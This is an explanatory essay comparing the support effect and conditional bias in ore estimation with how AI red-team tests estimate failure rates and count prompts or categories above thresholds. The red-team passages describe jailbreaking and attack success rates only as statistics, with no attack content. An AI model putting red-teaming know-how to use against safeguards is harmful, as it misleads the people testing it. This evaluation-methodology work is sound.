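# Small samples and cut-offs: the volume-variance effect in ore estimation and in reported AI failure rates

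## What do grade, support and cut-off mean, and what matches them in a red-team test?

In mining geology, the volume-variance effect means that small pieces of rock differ more from one another in metal content than large volumes of the same rock do. A mine that judges a deposit by small samples can therefore misjudge how much of it is worth digging. People who test AI models for harmful behaviour also work from small samples. They give a model a few hundred hostile prompts, count the harmful outputs and compare the rate with a limit. A geologist might expect the same error here, but whether it occurs depends on what grade, support and cut-off correspond to in a red-team test.

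### Ore, samples and blocks

Grade is the concentration of metal in a piece of ore. *Mining*, a teaching page that Jacob Sagi wrote for the British Columbia Institute of Technology in 1997, gives the example of 1 gram of copper in a 100-gram piece of rock, which is a grade of 1 per cent by weight. Miners never know the grade of every part of a deposit in advance. They drill, measure the samples and estimate the rest. They also set a cut-off, which is the minimum grade they will mine and process. They count rock below it as waste.

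According to *Practical Geostatistics* (Clark, 1979), a textbook for mining engineers, managers deciding whether to open a mine want to know the tonnage above any proposed cut-off (how much of the deposit counts as ore) and the average grade of that ore. Multiplying the two gives the ore's metal content, which is what the mine has to sell.

Suppose four pieces of ore have grades of 1, 1, 5 and 5 per cent. Their mean, or average, is 3 per cent. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each piece is 2 percentage points from the mean, so the variance is 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2 percentage points. It measures the typical spread in the same units as the grades.

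Sagi applies these ideas to an iron deposit treated as pieces of one cubic centimetre. Their grades have a mean of 40 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve in which about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. At a cut-off of 30 per cent, 84.1 per cent of the deposit is ore, with an average grade of 42.9 per cent. For every 100 tonnes of rock, the mine would process about 84 tonnes and recover 36 of the 40 tonnes of iron.

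That answer would suit a mine that could pick out rock one cubic centimetre at a time. Real mines accept or reject a far larger volume as a whole, called a block or selective mining unit. A grade's support is the size and shape of the volume over which it is averaged, so a chip and a block have different supports even when the chip comes from inside the block.

Clark shows how much this matters with a tin vein in Cornwall. The mine had driven nine horizontal tunnels through the vein, about 100 feet apart, and had taken a chip from the tunnel roof every 10 feet, 2,730 chips in all. At a cut-off of 25 pounds of tin oxide per ton, about 44 per cent of the chips were waste. But the mine selected panels 125 feet long and 100 feet high rather than individual chips, and it estimated each panel by averaging the chips along the tunnels above and below. Fewer than 8.5 per cent of those estimates fell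 below the same cut-off.

Neither percentage is a slip of arithmetic. Each describes a different way of dividing up the vein, and Clark concludes that nobody can say how much ore a deposit holds until they have fixed the size and shape of the unit of selection. (The 8.5 per cent still refers to estimates of the panels. Their true grades are a further matter.)

### Prompts, outputs and limits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Much of their work is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model produces something it would normally refuse. Red-teaming began as a way to discover what kinds of attack work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers increasingly use it to produce numbers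 as well.

In a red-team test, a judge scores each response 1 if it meets the criteria for a harmful output and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another AI model. The fraction of 1s is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova and colleagues treat as an estimate of the probability that an attack of the stated kind succeeds. That probability is the failure rate, and nobody observes it directly. Everything that follows depends on distinguishing the failure rate from the attack success rate, much as a mine has to distinguish the true grade of a block from its estimate.

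Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a failure rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is supposed to be attacking, and with what means) and the sampling method. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 prompts to eight models, with 24 prompts for each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime and privacy. They found that 11.08 per cent of responses were unsafe with the prompts as written, rising to 18.65 per cent when they rewrote the prompts as jailbreaks and tested the same models.

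A single prompt also has a failure rate, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The same prompt can yield a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. They found many prompts with a probability above zero but under 1 per cent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly reports that considerably more prompts produced at least one harmful output under repeated sampling than under a single sample.

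If a tester picks prompts at random from a pool and takes one output from each, the model's failure rate is the mean of the elicitation probabilities of all the prompts in the pool, just as the grade of a deposit is the mean of the grades of its parts.

The number of failures in such a test follows the binomial distribution, which describes the number of "yes" results in *n* independent trials when each has the same probability *p* of a "yes". A trial here is one scored attempt, though it is not always obvious what should count as one. The distribution has mean *np* and variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of failures by *n* gives the observed rate, whose standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With a failure rate of 10 per cent and 24 trials, the mean is 2.4 failures, but the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and there is an 8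 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 264 trials, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 points.

Testers then compare the result with a threshold, and they do so in several ways:

- **To pass a model.** In its risk framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. xAI (2026) still refers to thresholds in the version that took effect on 30 June, but no longer gives that figure.
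- **To grade a model.** MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out five grades, both overall and for each hazard. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1 per cent violating responses. The other four depend on a comparison with a reference system, and a model with more than 1.5 times as many violations as the reference gets "Fair" or, above three times, "Poor".
- **To flag a risk.** Jones and colleagues describe the common practice of raising a flag if any output in the evaluation shows the behaviour. A single failure is then enough.

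The thing being judged also differs. xAI judged a whole model, MLCommons grades both models and hazard categories within a model, and Jones and colleagues apply a threshold to individual prompts. This report calls each of these a "unit", and the share above the threshold is the fraction of units whose failure rate exceeds it. Jones and colleagues call this share the "behavior frequency" when the units are prompts. In its published results for fifteen systems of the 2024 generation, MLCommons graded two "Fair" and one "Poor", so a fifth of the systems had observed failure rates above the 1.5-times line.

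Two models with the same failure rate can have different shares of prompts above a threshold. Suppose one model produces harmful output half the time on ten of 100 prompts and never on the other ninety. Its failure rate is 5 per cent, the same as that of a model with a 5 per cent probability of failing on each of the 100 prompts. If the threshold is a 10 per cent probability of failure, a tenth of the prompts are above it for the first model and none are for the second.

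### A table of correspondences

The table below pairs terms from ore estimation with terms from red-team testing. These pairings are a hypothesis to test, and the last column gives a reason to doubt each one.

| Mining | Red-team evaluation | Why the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Unit (a prompt, a hazard category or a model) | A block has a definite volume; a hazard category has whatever prompts its designers put in it |
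| Grade | Failure rate | Grade belongs to the rock; a failure rate depends on the test procedure as well |
| Cut-off | Threshold | A mine wants the material above its cut-off; a developer wants nothing above the threshold |
| Tonnage above cut-off | Share above the threshold | Tonnage measures mass; the share counts a rare prompt and a common one alike, unless the tester weights them by use |
| Metal content | Total harmful outputs | The metal is already in the ground; the number of harmful outputs grows with use |

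Both quantities in the last row are an amount multiplied by a proportion. Tonnes of ore times grade gives tonnes of metal, and a million uses at a failure rate of 5 per cent give, on average, 50,000 harmful outputs. If we count only the metal in ore above the cut-off, the counterpart is the number of harmful outputs from units above the threshold.

Support is missing from the table because two things in a red-team test could correspond to it. The first is the number of trials per unit. Observed rates from 24 trials scatter more widely than observed rates from 264, much as the grades of chips scatter more widely than those of panels. But a chip has a true grade of its own, while a set of 24 trials gives only a rough estimate of a failure rate that doesn't depend on how many trials are run. The second is the grouping of prompts. A hazard category's failure rate is an average of its prompts'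 elicitation probabilities, just as a block's grade is an average of the grades of the pieces inside it. Grouping is closer to what a geologist means by support, though it is unrelated to the number of trials.

### Three questions behind one threshold

Suppose a tester reports that a model gave harmful answers in 4 of 100 independent trials on random prompts, and that the limit is 5 per cent. A reader might want to know the model's failure rate, whether that rate is below the limit, or, if there are results for many prompts, categories or models, how many of them exceed it. Sampling noise, the chance variation in which prompts and outputs the tester gets, affects the answer to each question differently.

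The noise makes the estimate of the failure rate itself imprecise. If the true rate is 4 per cent, the observed rate from 100 trials has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. It will be too high in some tests and too low in others, but the errors average out to zero over many repetitions, so the estimate is unbiased.

A model passes if its measured failure rate is below the limit, and noise in that rate can produce a wrong result. A model with a true failure rate of 6 per cent should fail a test that requires fewer than 5 harmful answers in 100, but by the binomial distribution it will pass 28 per cent of the time. The risk shrinks as the true rate moves away from the limit or as the number of trials grows.

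The tester's problem resembles the miner's when the tester counts units above a threshold. Suppose a tester runs 24 random prompts in each of eleven hazard categories and sets a threshold of 10 per cent, so that a category appears to exceed it when 3 or more of its 24 trials fail. If every category has a true failure rate of 5 per cent, none is over the threshold, but each has a 12 per cent chance of appearing to be, and the tester will report 1.3 categories on average. If every category has a true rate of 15 per cent, all eleven are over, but the tester will find only about eight on average. Repeating the test and averaging the counts does not remove the error, because the expected count is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

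## Why does sample size change the tonnage found above a cut-off?

Whether a small piece of ore is above a cut-off depends only on its own grade. But a mine that selects whole blocks by their average grade processes some poor pieces that lie among rich ones and discards some rich pieces that lie among poor ones. These two groups seldom weigh the same, so the tonnage above the cut-off changes with block size.

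The tonnage can rise or fall, depending on where the cut-off is and the shape of the grade distribution. The size of the change depends on how much of the variation in grade lies within blocks rather than between them.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a mine handles the same four pieces of ore, with grades of 1, 1, 5 and 5 per cent, in blocks of two. The piece grades have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. If the two poor pieces are in the same block, the blocks have grades of 1 and 5 per cent, and the variance is still 4. If each poor piece is in a block with a rich one, both blocks have a grade of 3 per cent and the variance is zero. The mean is 3 per cent in both cases, because every piece counts equally towards its block and every block counts equally towards the deposit.

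The South African mining engineer Danie Krige found the general rule in data from the Witwatersrand gold deposits. Geologists call it Krige's additivity rule:

*variance of small volumes in the deposit = variance of small volumes within blocks + variance of blocks in the deposit*

The middle term is the average variance within a block. The rule gives 4 = 0 + 4 when the poor pieces are side by side, and 4 = 4 + 0 when each poor piece is next to a rich one.

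Krige found the rule by experiment, but a little algebra proves it. Let *g* be the grade of a piece, *b* the grade of the block that contains it and *m* the mean of the deposit. Then *g* − *m* = (*g* − *b*) + (*b* − *m*). Squaring both sides gives

(*g* − *m*)² = (*g* − *b*)² + (*b* − *m*)² + 2(*g* − *b*)(*b* − *m*).

Averaging each term over all the pieces in the deposit turns the left side into the variance of the pieces. On the right, the first term becomes the variance within blocks and the second becomes the variance of the blocks. The last term averages to zero, because *b* − *m* is the same for every piece in a block and the differences *g* − *b* add up to zero within each block.

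The proof requires that the blocks be equal in size and that each block's grade be the plain average of the grades of its pieces. It holds for any distribution of grades and any arrangement of rich and poor pieces. Block grades therefore never vary more than piece grades, and they vary less whenever the pieces within a block differ in grade, a result called the support effect.

### Why a million pieces only halve the spread

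Krige's rule does not tell a geologist how large each part is. If the pieces in a block were independent of one another, the answer would be easy, since the variance of an average of *n* independent values is the variance of one value divided by *n*. Rock does not behave this way. In the BCIT iron example, pieces of one cubic centimetre have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A block of one cubic metre contains a million of them, yet the standard deviation of the blocks is 5 points. A million independent pieces would have reduced it by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million, to 0.01 points. (The page gives this factor as roughly 33, which is a slip.)

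The reason is that neighbouring pieces resemble each other. Averaging cancels the differences among the pieces in a block, but it cannot cancel whatever they have in common. If σ² is the variance of single pieces and ρ is the average correlation between two different pieces in the same block (0 if their grades are unrelated, 1 if they move exactly together), then

*variance of blocks* = σ² × [1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ].

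As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the variance of the blocks settles at ρσ². In the BCIT example the variance falls from 100 to 25, so ρ must be about 0.25. The average of a cubic metre of that ore varies as much as the average of four independent pieces. By Krige's rule, the other 75 units of variance are within the blocks.

To predict the reduction in a real deposit, a geologist has to measure how the resemblance fades with distance. The usual tool is the semi-variogram, a graph of how much the grades of two samples differ on average when they lie a given distance apart. For a distance *h*, take every pair of samples that far apart, square the difference between their grades, average the squares and halve the result:

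γ(*h*) = ½ × average of (*g*₁ − *g*₂)².

Clark calculates one by hand for an iron deposit with boreholes 100 feet apart on a square grid. The 36 pairs of holes 100 feet apart from east to west give a value of 1.46 squared percentage points, which rises to 3.30 at 200 feet and 6.70 at 400 feet. From north to south the value rises much faster, from 5.35 at 100 feet to 18.88 at 300 feet. Grades in this deposit stay similar over longer distances from east to west, so a long block laid east to west would contain less variation than the same block laid north to south. Support therefore includes a volume's shape as well as its size.

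A typical semi-variogram climbs from zero and then levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the range, beyond which two samples resemble each other no more than any two samples picked at random. The height at which it levels off is the sill, which equals the ordinary variance of the samples. The model that Clark uses most often, called the spherical model, has the formula

γ(*h*) = *C* × [1.5(*h*/*a*) − 0.5(*h*/*a*)³] for distances up to *a*, and *C* beyond,

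where *a* is the range and *C* the sill.

Some semi-variograms seem to start well above zero, because even samples taken very close together differ. Geologists call this jump the nugget effect. In a nickel deposit that Clark describes, it accounts for about 16 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of the grades. This part of the variation behaves like independent noise, so it averages out quickly as blocks get larger. Large blocks still differ in grade because of the variation that persists over long distances.

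The variance within a block is the average of the semi-variogram, γ, over every possible pair of points in the block, because the variance of any group equals half the average squared difference between two members drawn at random. If the block is small compared with the range, most pairs are close together and have similar grades, so averaging over the block removes little of the variance. If the block is many times larger than the range, most pairs are farther apart than the range, and nearly all the variance is within the block.

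Clark's lead and zinc borehole is an example of the first case. The top five cores, each 1.52 metres long, contain 8.44, 6.21, 4.01, 3.23 and 2.62 per cent zinc, a gradual decline. She estimates a range of 12.9 metres and a variance of 11.2 at single points. The variance of the 1.52-metre cores is about 10.5, so averaging over each core removes only about 6 per cent of the variance. When she joined the cores into lengths of 3.04 and 4.56 metres, the semi-variogram dropped further each time.

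### From a narrower spread to a different tonnage

Clark works through another iron deposit. Its grades follow a normal distribution with a mean of 48 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, measured on samples small enough to treat as points. The semi-variogram is spherical with a range of 400 feet. The mine plans to select blocks of 100 by 100 by 50 feet.

The sides of the block are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125 of the range, and for those proportions Clark's table gives a within-block variance of 0.209 of the sill. The sill is 5² = 25, so the within-block variance is 0.209 × 25 = 5.225. By Krige's rule, the variance between blocks is 25 − 5.225 = 19.775, a standard deviation of 4.45 points.

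For a normal distribution, the share above a cut-off *c* is 1 − Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *m*)/σ is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations and Φ(*z*) is the share below it. With a cut-off of 44 per cent, *z* is −0.8 for the point samples, so 78.8 per cent of the deposit lies above the cut-off. For the blocks, *z* is −0.9 and the share is 81.6 per cent.

In a deposit of 100 million tonnes, the blocks would yield 2.8 million tonnes more ore than estimated from the samples, at a slightly lower average grade (about 49.5 per cent instead of 49.8). Block grades vary less than sample grades, and the cut-off is below the mean, so a smaller share of the deposit falls below the cut-off and is discarded.

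The difference is modest here because the blocks are small compared with the range. In the BCIT example, where the standard deviation halves, the ore above a 30 per cent cut-off grows from 84.1 to 97.7 per cent of the deposit, and its average grade falls from 42.9 to 40.3 per cent.

The contrast is greater still in Clark's Cornish tin vein, where 44 per cent of chips fell below the cut-off of 25 pounds of tin oxide per ton, compared with under 8.5 per cent of panel estimates. Each estimate averaged roughly 25 chips. Some chips contained 300 pounds per ton or more, whereas the panel estimates seldom exceeded about 150. The tunnels had average grades of between 35 and 80 pounds per ton, all above the cut-off, so averaging raised most of the low values above it.

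Clark's later paper *Statistics or geostatistics?* (2010) describes what appears to be the same vein. The vein is almost vertical and averages about 23 inches thick, with a range of 1 to 127 inches. Each panel is therefore close to a flat sheet, and its middle is far from its edges. The chips come only from the edges, so the tin figures combine the support effect with estimation errors, which behave differently.

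Clark's last two examples avoid that complication because she calculates the block distributions from a model. Both deposits have lognormal grades, which means the logarithm of the grade follows a normal distribution. Such a deposit has many poor pieces and a long tail of rich ones, and the lognormal distribution fits the grades of many metals better than the normal distribution does.

The lead and zinc deposit has a mean of 12 per cent combined metal and a standard deviation of 8 points. Its range is 15 metres, and blocks of 10 by 10 by 5 metres have a standard deviation of 5.56 points. The uranium deposit has a mean of 0.30 per cent uranium oxide and a standard deviation of 1.05 points, three and a half times the mean. Its range is 40 metres, and blocks of 25 by 25 by 10 metres have a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

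| Deposit | Cut-off (%) | Points above cut-off (%) | Blocks above cut-off (%) | Average grade of those points (%) | Average grade of those blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and zinc | 4 | 93.4 | 98.8 | 12.62 | 12.10 |
| Lead and zinc | 6 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 13.90 | 12.68 |
| Lead and zinc | 8 | 64.3 | 75.8 | 15.58 | 13.82 |
| Lead and zinc | 10 | 49.9 | 57.6 | 17.48 | 15.34 |
| Uranium | 0.05 | 62.2 | 71.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
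| Uranium | 0.10 | 45.2 | 52.7 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Uranium | 0.15 | 35.5 | 41.4 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Uranium | 0.20 | 29.1 | 33.7 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

In every row, the blocks give more ore than the point samples, but at a lower grade. With a cut-off of 8 per cent, a manager who planned the lead and zinc mine from the point samples would expect to process 64 per cent of the deposit at a grade of 15.6 per cent. The mine would actually process 76 per cent of it at 13.8 per cent. In the uranium deposit, the gap in tonnage shrinks from 9.0 percentage points to 4.6 as the cut-off rises, which suggests that the block and point shares will cross at a higher cut-off.

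### Does the direction reverse at the mean?

According to the BCIT page, the effect "flips" when the cut-off is above the mean, and Clark says the same after her iron example. This is true for a normal distribution. When the cut-off equals the mean, *z* is zero whatever the standard deviation, so half the points and half the blocks lie above it. A smaller standard deviation puts more of the deposit above the cut-off if the cut-off is below the mean, and less if it is above the mean.

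*Classical Statistical Theory in Geostatistics*, a chapter of a University of the Witwatersrand dissertation, adapts an example from Michel David's 1977 textbook. An iron deposit of 100 million tonnes has a mean grade of 54 per cent, and the mine intends to sell all ore above 60 per cent to one customer. The sample grades have a standard deviation of 7 points, which implies that 19.5 million tonnes are above the cut-off, with an average grade of 63.9 per cent. The grades of the mining blocks have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the mine can deliver only 6.7 million tonnes, about a third as much, at an average of 61.8 per cent.

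The rule fails for lopsided distributions. Suppose a deposit consists of ten pieces of rock, nine of them barren and one with a grade of 10 per cent, so the mean is 1 per cent. If the pieces are grouped into five blocks of two, one block has a grade of 5 per cent and the other four are barren. At a cut-off of 2 per cent, one piece in ten counts as ore, compared with one block in five, so the samples understate the tonnage even though the cut-off is twice the mean. They overstate it only when the cut-off passes 5 per cent, where one piece in ten is still ore but none of the blocks are.

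When a rich piece is averaged with a barren neighbour, the average can exceed the cut-off, and both pieces then count towards the tonnage above it. Where a few pieces are very rich and most are below the mean, averaging can lift many of the poor pieces past a cut-off well above the mean. If the distribution is skewed the other way, with nine pieces at 10 per cent and one barren, the crossing (the cut-off above which averaging reduces the tonnage instead of increasing it) moves below the mean.

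For two lognormal distributions, the crossing has an exact formula. Let both have the mean *m*, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the grade. (If the grades have standard deviation σ, then *s*² = ln(1 + σ²/*m*²).) The logarithms have a mean of ln *m* − *s*²/2, so the cut-off *c* lies

*z* = ln(*c*/*m*)/*s* + *s*/2

standard deviations above the mean of the logarithms, and the share above the cut-off is again 1 − Φ(*z*). Points and blocks have the same share when they have the same *z*. Writing *s*₁ for the points and *s*₂ for the blocks,

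ln(*c*/*m*)/*s*₁ + *s*₁/2 = ln(*c*/*m*)/*s*₂ + *s*₂/2.

Collecting the terms gives ln(*c*/*m*) × (1/*s*₁ − 1/*s*₂) = (*s*₂ − *s*₁)/2. The bracket on the left equals (*s*₂ − *s*₁)/(*s*₁*s*₂), so the factor *s*₂ − *s*₁ cancels and

*c* = *m* × exp(*s*₁*s*₂/2).

The exponent is positive, so the crossing is always above the mean, by an amount that depends on how lopsided the grades are. In Clark's lead and zinc deposit, *s*₁ is 0.61 and *s*₂ is 0.44, which puts the crossing at 13.7 per cent against a mean of 12. The textbook rule would give a mine there the wrong answer only if the mine's cut-off fell between 12 and 13.7 per cent.

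In the uranium deposit, *s*₁ is 1.61 and *s*₂ is 1.42, and the crossing is at about 0.94 per cent, three times the mean of 0.30 per cent. The samples understate the tonnage at every cut-off below the crossing, including all four in Clark's table. At a cut-off equal to the mean, for example, 21 per cent of the points are ore, against 24 per cent of the blocks. At the crossing, both shares are about 6.5 per cent. Above it, the samples overstate the tonnage, though only slightly at first. At a cut-off of 2 per cent, 2.4 per cent of the points are ore, against 2.0 per cent of the blocks.

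These figures follow Clark in assuming that block grades are lognormal because point grades are, but an average of lognormal values is not exactly lognormal. A simpler correction for block size, described in the Witwatersrand chapter, moves every grade towards the mean by the same proportion, which would put the crossing at the mean whatever the shape of the distribution. That correction is hard to believe for this deposit, because it would leave no block with a grade below 0.083 per cent, although half the points are below that grade. The exact position of the crossing is therefore uncertain, but there is no reason to expect it at the mean when grades are strongly skewed.

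Whatever the cut-off, selecting ore in larger units reduces the amount of metal in the ore beyond what the same tonnage would hold at exactly the cut-off grade. This surplus is the share of the deposit that counts as ore multiplied by the amount by which the ore's average grade exceeds the cut-off. In Clark's iron deposit, with a cut-off of 44 per cent, it is 4.6 tonnes of iron per 100 tonnes of rock for selection by points and 4.4 for selection by blocks. In David's deposit, where the tonnage of ore changes in the opposite direction, the surplus also falls, from 0.76 tonnes to 0.12.

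This surplus can never be larger for blocks than for points. A miner who could select single pieces could still take all of the ore blocks and none of the waste blocks. He could then increase the surplus by removing poor pieces from the ore and adding rich pieces from the waste. The tonnage may rise or fall, depending on whether he adds more than he removes.

The same arithmetic applies outside mining. The Witwatersrand chapter describes a hypothetical clean-up team that divides polluted land into regions and treats every region with more than 145 milligrams of a chemical per square metre. The regions have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, so just under 11 per cent of them need treatment. If the team drew larger regions and the standard deviation fell to 10, only 0.6 per cent would need treatment, even though the total amount of the chemical in the ground would be the same.

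### Two true answers

These differences do not come from measurement error. If Clark's model of the iron deposit is right, a laboratory that measured the whole deposit without error would still find 78.8 per cent of the points and 81.6 per cent of the blocks above 44 per cent iron. Drilling more holes would make both percentages more precise, but it would not make them equal.

Mines ParisTech's *Block variances*, a programming tutorial, separates the effect from measurement error by using simulated data. The program generates a value at every node of a fine grid, so the deposit is fully known. It then groups the nodes into larger cells and gives each cell the average of the nodes inside it. The cell averages have a lower variance than the node values, even though all of them are exact.

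The answer for a mine depends on how finely it can separate ore from waste when it digs. Dagbert (1987), in *Cut-off grades*, gives examples of selective mining units. In some uranium mines the unit is a single truckload, because instruments measure the radioactivity of each truck. In an open pit it is more often the smallest zone that the mine can mark as ore from its blast holes, such as a block of 5 by 5 by 10 metres.

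Smaller units let a mine separate rich rock from poor more precisely, but they may need different equipment and cost more to dig. The Witwatersrand chapter points out that the better ore may not cover the extra cost. It also notes that grade and tonnage calculations assume the mine knows which blocks are truly above the cut-off. In practice, the mine has to choose blocks by their estimated grades.

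## Why do blocks that tested rich turn out poorer?

A mine that picks the blocks with the highest estimated grades gets some that are truly rich and some whose samples happened to come from unusually rich spots. The second kind turn out poorer than estimated when the mill processes them. Geologists call the consequences of choosing blocks by estimate the information effect. *Two Ordinary Kriging Approaches to Predicting Block Grade Distributions* explains that a mine classifies a block as ore by its estimated grade, but the metal it recovers depends on the block's true grade.

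The information effect, unlike the support effect, comes from error in the estimates and occurs even when block size stays the same.

### How far a few samples can be trusted

Krige described the problem in *A Statistical Approach to Some Basic Mine Valuation Problems on the Witwatersrand* (1951). The gold mines where he worked usually estimated a block's grade as the plain average of the samples taken inside it or along its border, according to *The Connection between Kriging and Large Neural Networks* (Marinescu, 2026). Krige calculated that a single sample falls within 40 per cent of the true block value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an average of ten samples and 97 per cent for an average of fifty. To get within 10 per cent of the true value nine times in ten, a mine needs about 500 samples.

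The numbers are so large because gold grades vary greatly over short distances. Krige's figures match a lognormal distribution in which single samples from a block have a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the block's grade. If the samples are independent, the typical error of their average is 1.3 times the block's grade divided by the square root of the number of samples, or 41 per cent of the grade for ten samples, 18 per cent for fifty and 6 per cent for 500.

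### A correct average made of incorrect groups

Krige then compared the listed and true values of blocks for a mine that takes 60 samples per block and has an overall mean of 4.9 pennyweights (dwt) of gold per ton. One pennyweight is about 1.56 grams. The results for the richest and poorest blocks were as follows.

| Group | Average on paper (dwt/ton) | True average of the same blocks (dwt/ton) | Blocks listed in this range (%) | Blocks truly in this range (%) |
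|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8.95 dwt/ton | 11.20 | 9.73 | 6.80 | 5.28 |
| Below 2.55 dwt/ton | 2.05 | 2.42 | 12.57 | 9.55 |

A manager who budgeted from the list would get 13 per cent less gold from the rich blocks than expected. The poor blocks would contain 18 per cent more than their listed values. The list also has about 30 per cent more blocks in both the rich and poor groups than belong there.

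Yet the average over the whole mine is right, because the errors cancel. The rich group is overvalued by 1.47 dwt, or 0.10 dwt per ton averaged over all the blocks. The poor group is undervalued by 0.37 dwt, or 0.05 dwt per ton over all the blocks. The other 80.6 per cent of blocks are undervalued by about 0.07 dwt on average, which offsets the remaining overvaluation.

A smaller example shows how this can happen when the sampling is fair. Suppose 80 blocks have a true grade of 4 dwt and 20 have a true grade of 8, and sampling is equally likely to put any block 2 dwt too high or 2 dwt too low. On average, 40 blocks will be listed at 2 dwt, 50 at 6 and 10 at 10. The true grade is 4 for every block listed at 2, and 8 for every block listed at 10. The 50 listed at 6 are 40 ordinary blocks that tested too high and 10 rich blocks that tested too low, so their true average is only 4.8. Every listed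 grade is wrong, but the listed grades average 4.8 dwt, the same as the true grades.

This kind of error is conditional bias, the average error among blocks picked out by the value of their estimates. McLennan and Deutsch, in *Conditional Bias of Geostatistical Simulation for Estimation of Recoverable Reserves*, define it with *Z* for the true grade of a block and *Z*\* for its estimate. An estimate is conditionally biased when

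E{*Z* | *Z*\* = *z*} ≠ *z*,

which means that the blocks estimated at *z* do not have an average true grade of *z*.

Blocks with high estimates are overestimated on average, even though blocks with high true grades are estimated correctly on average. *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression* (2024) notes that Krige took the estimates to be right on average for blocks of any given true grade, but saw from the data that blocks with a given estimate did not have that true grade on average. In the small example, the 20 blocks with a true grade of 8 are listed at 8 on average, half of them at 6 and half at 10. Accounts of Krige's discovery often say that "high-grade blocks are overestimated", which is true only if "high-grade" refers to the estimate.

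More blocks test as rich than actually are rich, because there are far more middling blocks than rich ones. Even if only a small proportion of the middling blocks test as rich, they can outnumber the rich blocks that don't.

### Krige's correction

Krige moved each estimate towards the mean of the mine, because a high estimate is probably too high and a low one too low. When cases are picked for an extreme measurement, their true values tend to be less extreme, a pattern statisticians call regression toward the mean. South African engineers came to call it the "regression effect", according to *Regression revisited (again)* (2015).

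How far to move an estimate depends on how much of the variation in the list is real. Suppose each listed value is the true grade plus an error that averages zero for blocks of every true grade. The errors then add to the spread:

*variance of listed values = variance of true grades + variance of errors*.

The best straight line for predicting true grades from listed values has a slope of

*b* = variance of true grades / variance of listed values.

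If the samples were perfect, *b* would be 1 and the listed values could stand. If the listed values were nearly all noise, *b* would be close to 0 and every block would get nearly the same estimate, the mean of the mine. In between, the corrected estimate is

*b* × (average of the block's samples) + (1 − *b*) × (average of the mine).

Marinescu describes Krige's original method as a weighted sum of this kind.

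The table gives a rough value for *b*. The rich and poor groups differ by 9.15 dwt in listed grade and by 7.31 dwt in true grade, a slope of 0.80. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rich group's estimate falls from 11.20 to 9.94 dwt, and the poor group's rises from 2.05 to 2.62. Both are closer to the true values of 9.73 and 2.42, but still somewhat too high, because the relation between listed and true grades is curved. Krige had found that block grades were close to lognormal. Applying the same weights to the logarithms, with an upward adjustment of 2 per cent to keep the overall mean at 4.9, gives estimates of 9.7 and 2.5 dwt.

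The same kind of correction, now usually called shrinkage, can be applied to failure rates.

### Estimates that vary too little

The correction creates a new difficulty. If it works perfectly, the blocks estimated at any grade really do have that average grade, so the true grade of a block equals its corrected estimate plus a leftover error that averages zero at every value of the estimate. The variances now add up the other way:

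*variance of true grades = variance of corrected estimates + variance of leftover errors*.

The corrected estimates therefore vary less than the true grades, unless they have no error at all. Geologists call this smoothing, and it is the opposite of the error in the raw averages, which vary too much. Smoothing is most familiar from kriging, the method that the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed and named after Krige.

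Kriging estimates the grade of a block as a weighted sum of individual samples, whereas Krige's method combined only two averages. The weights minimize the expected squared error and depend on how the similarity between grades changes with distance, which the semi-variogram describes. In simple kriging, where the mean of the deposit is known, the estimate starts from that mean and moves part of the way towards the data. When a block has only one noisy measurement, Marinescu's formula for simple kriging reduces to Krige's correction, with the same slope *b*.

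*On the Reduction of Algorithmic Smoothing of Kriged Estimates* (2014), which uses data from a mined-out South African gold mine, distinguishes smoothing caused by too few samples from smoothing added by the estimation procedure. The first kind can't be reduced much without more drilling or sampling.

A simulated deposit shows how large the effect can be. McLennan and Deutsch generated 1,728,000 grades one metre apart, with a mean of 1.0, and averaged them into blocks of 10 by 10 by 10 metres. The true variance of the block grades was 0.52. They then estimated the block grades from 216 samples on a 20-metre grid by ordinary kriging, which does not require a known mean. When each estimate could use up to 24 samples, the variance of the estimates was only 0.20. With a maximum of four samples, it was 0.55, close to the true value.

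The four-sample version got the spread right but had a much larger conditional bias. Its slope of true grades on estimates was 0.53, against 0.88 for the 24-sample version. A block estimated at 0.5 above the mean was therefore only about 0.27 above it on average. A mine with a cut-off of 1.4 would process a block estimated at 1.5, though the block's expected true grade was about 1.27.

Using fewer samples widened the spread of the estimates, but the two versions ranked the blocks about equally well. The correlation between estimates and true grades was about 0.55 in both. That correlation equals the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the estimates and divided by the standard deviation of the true grades.

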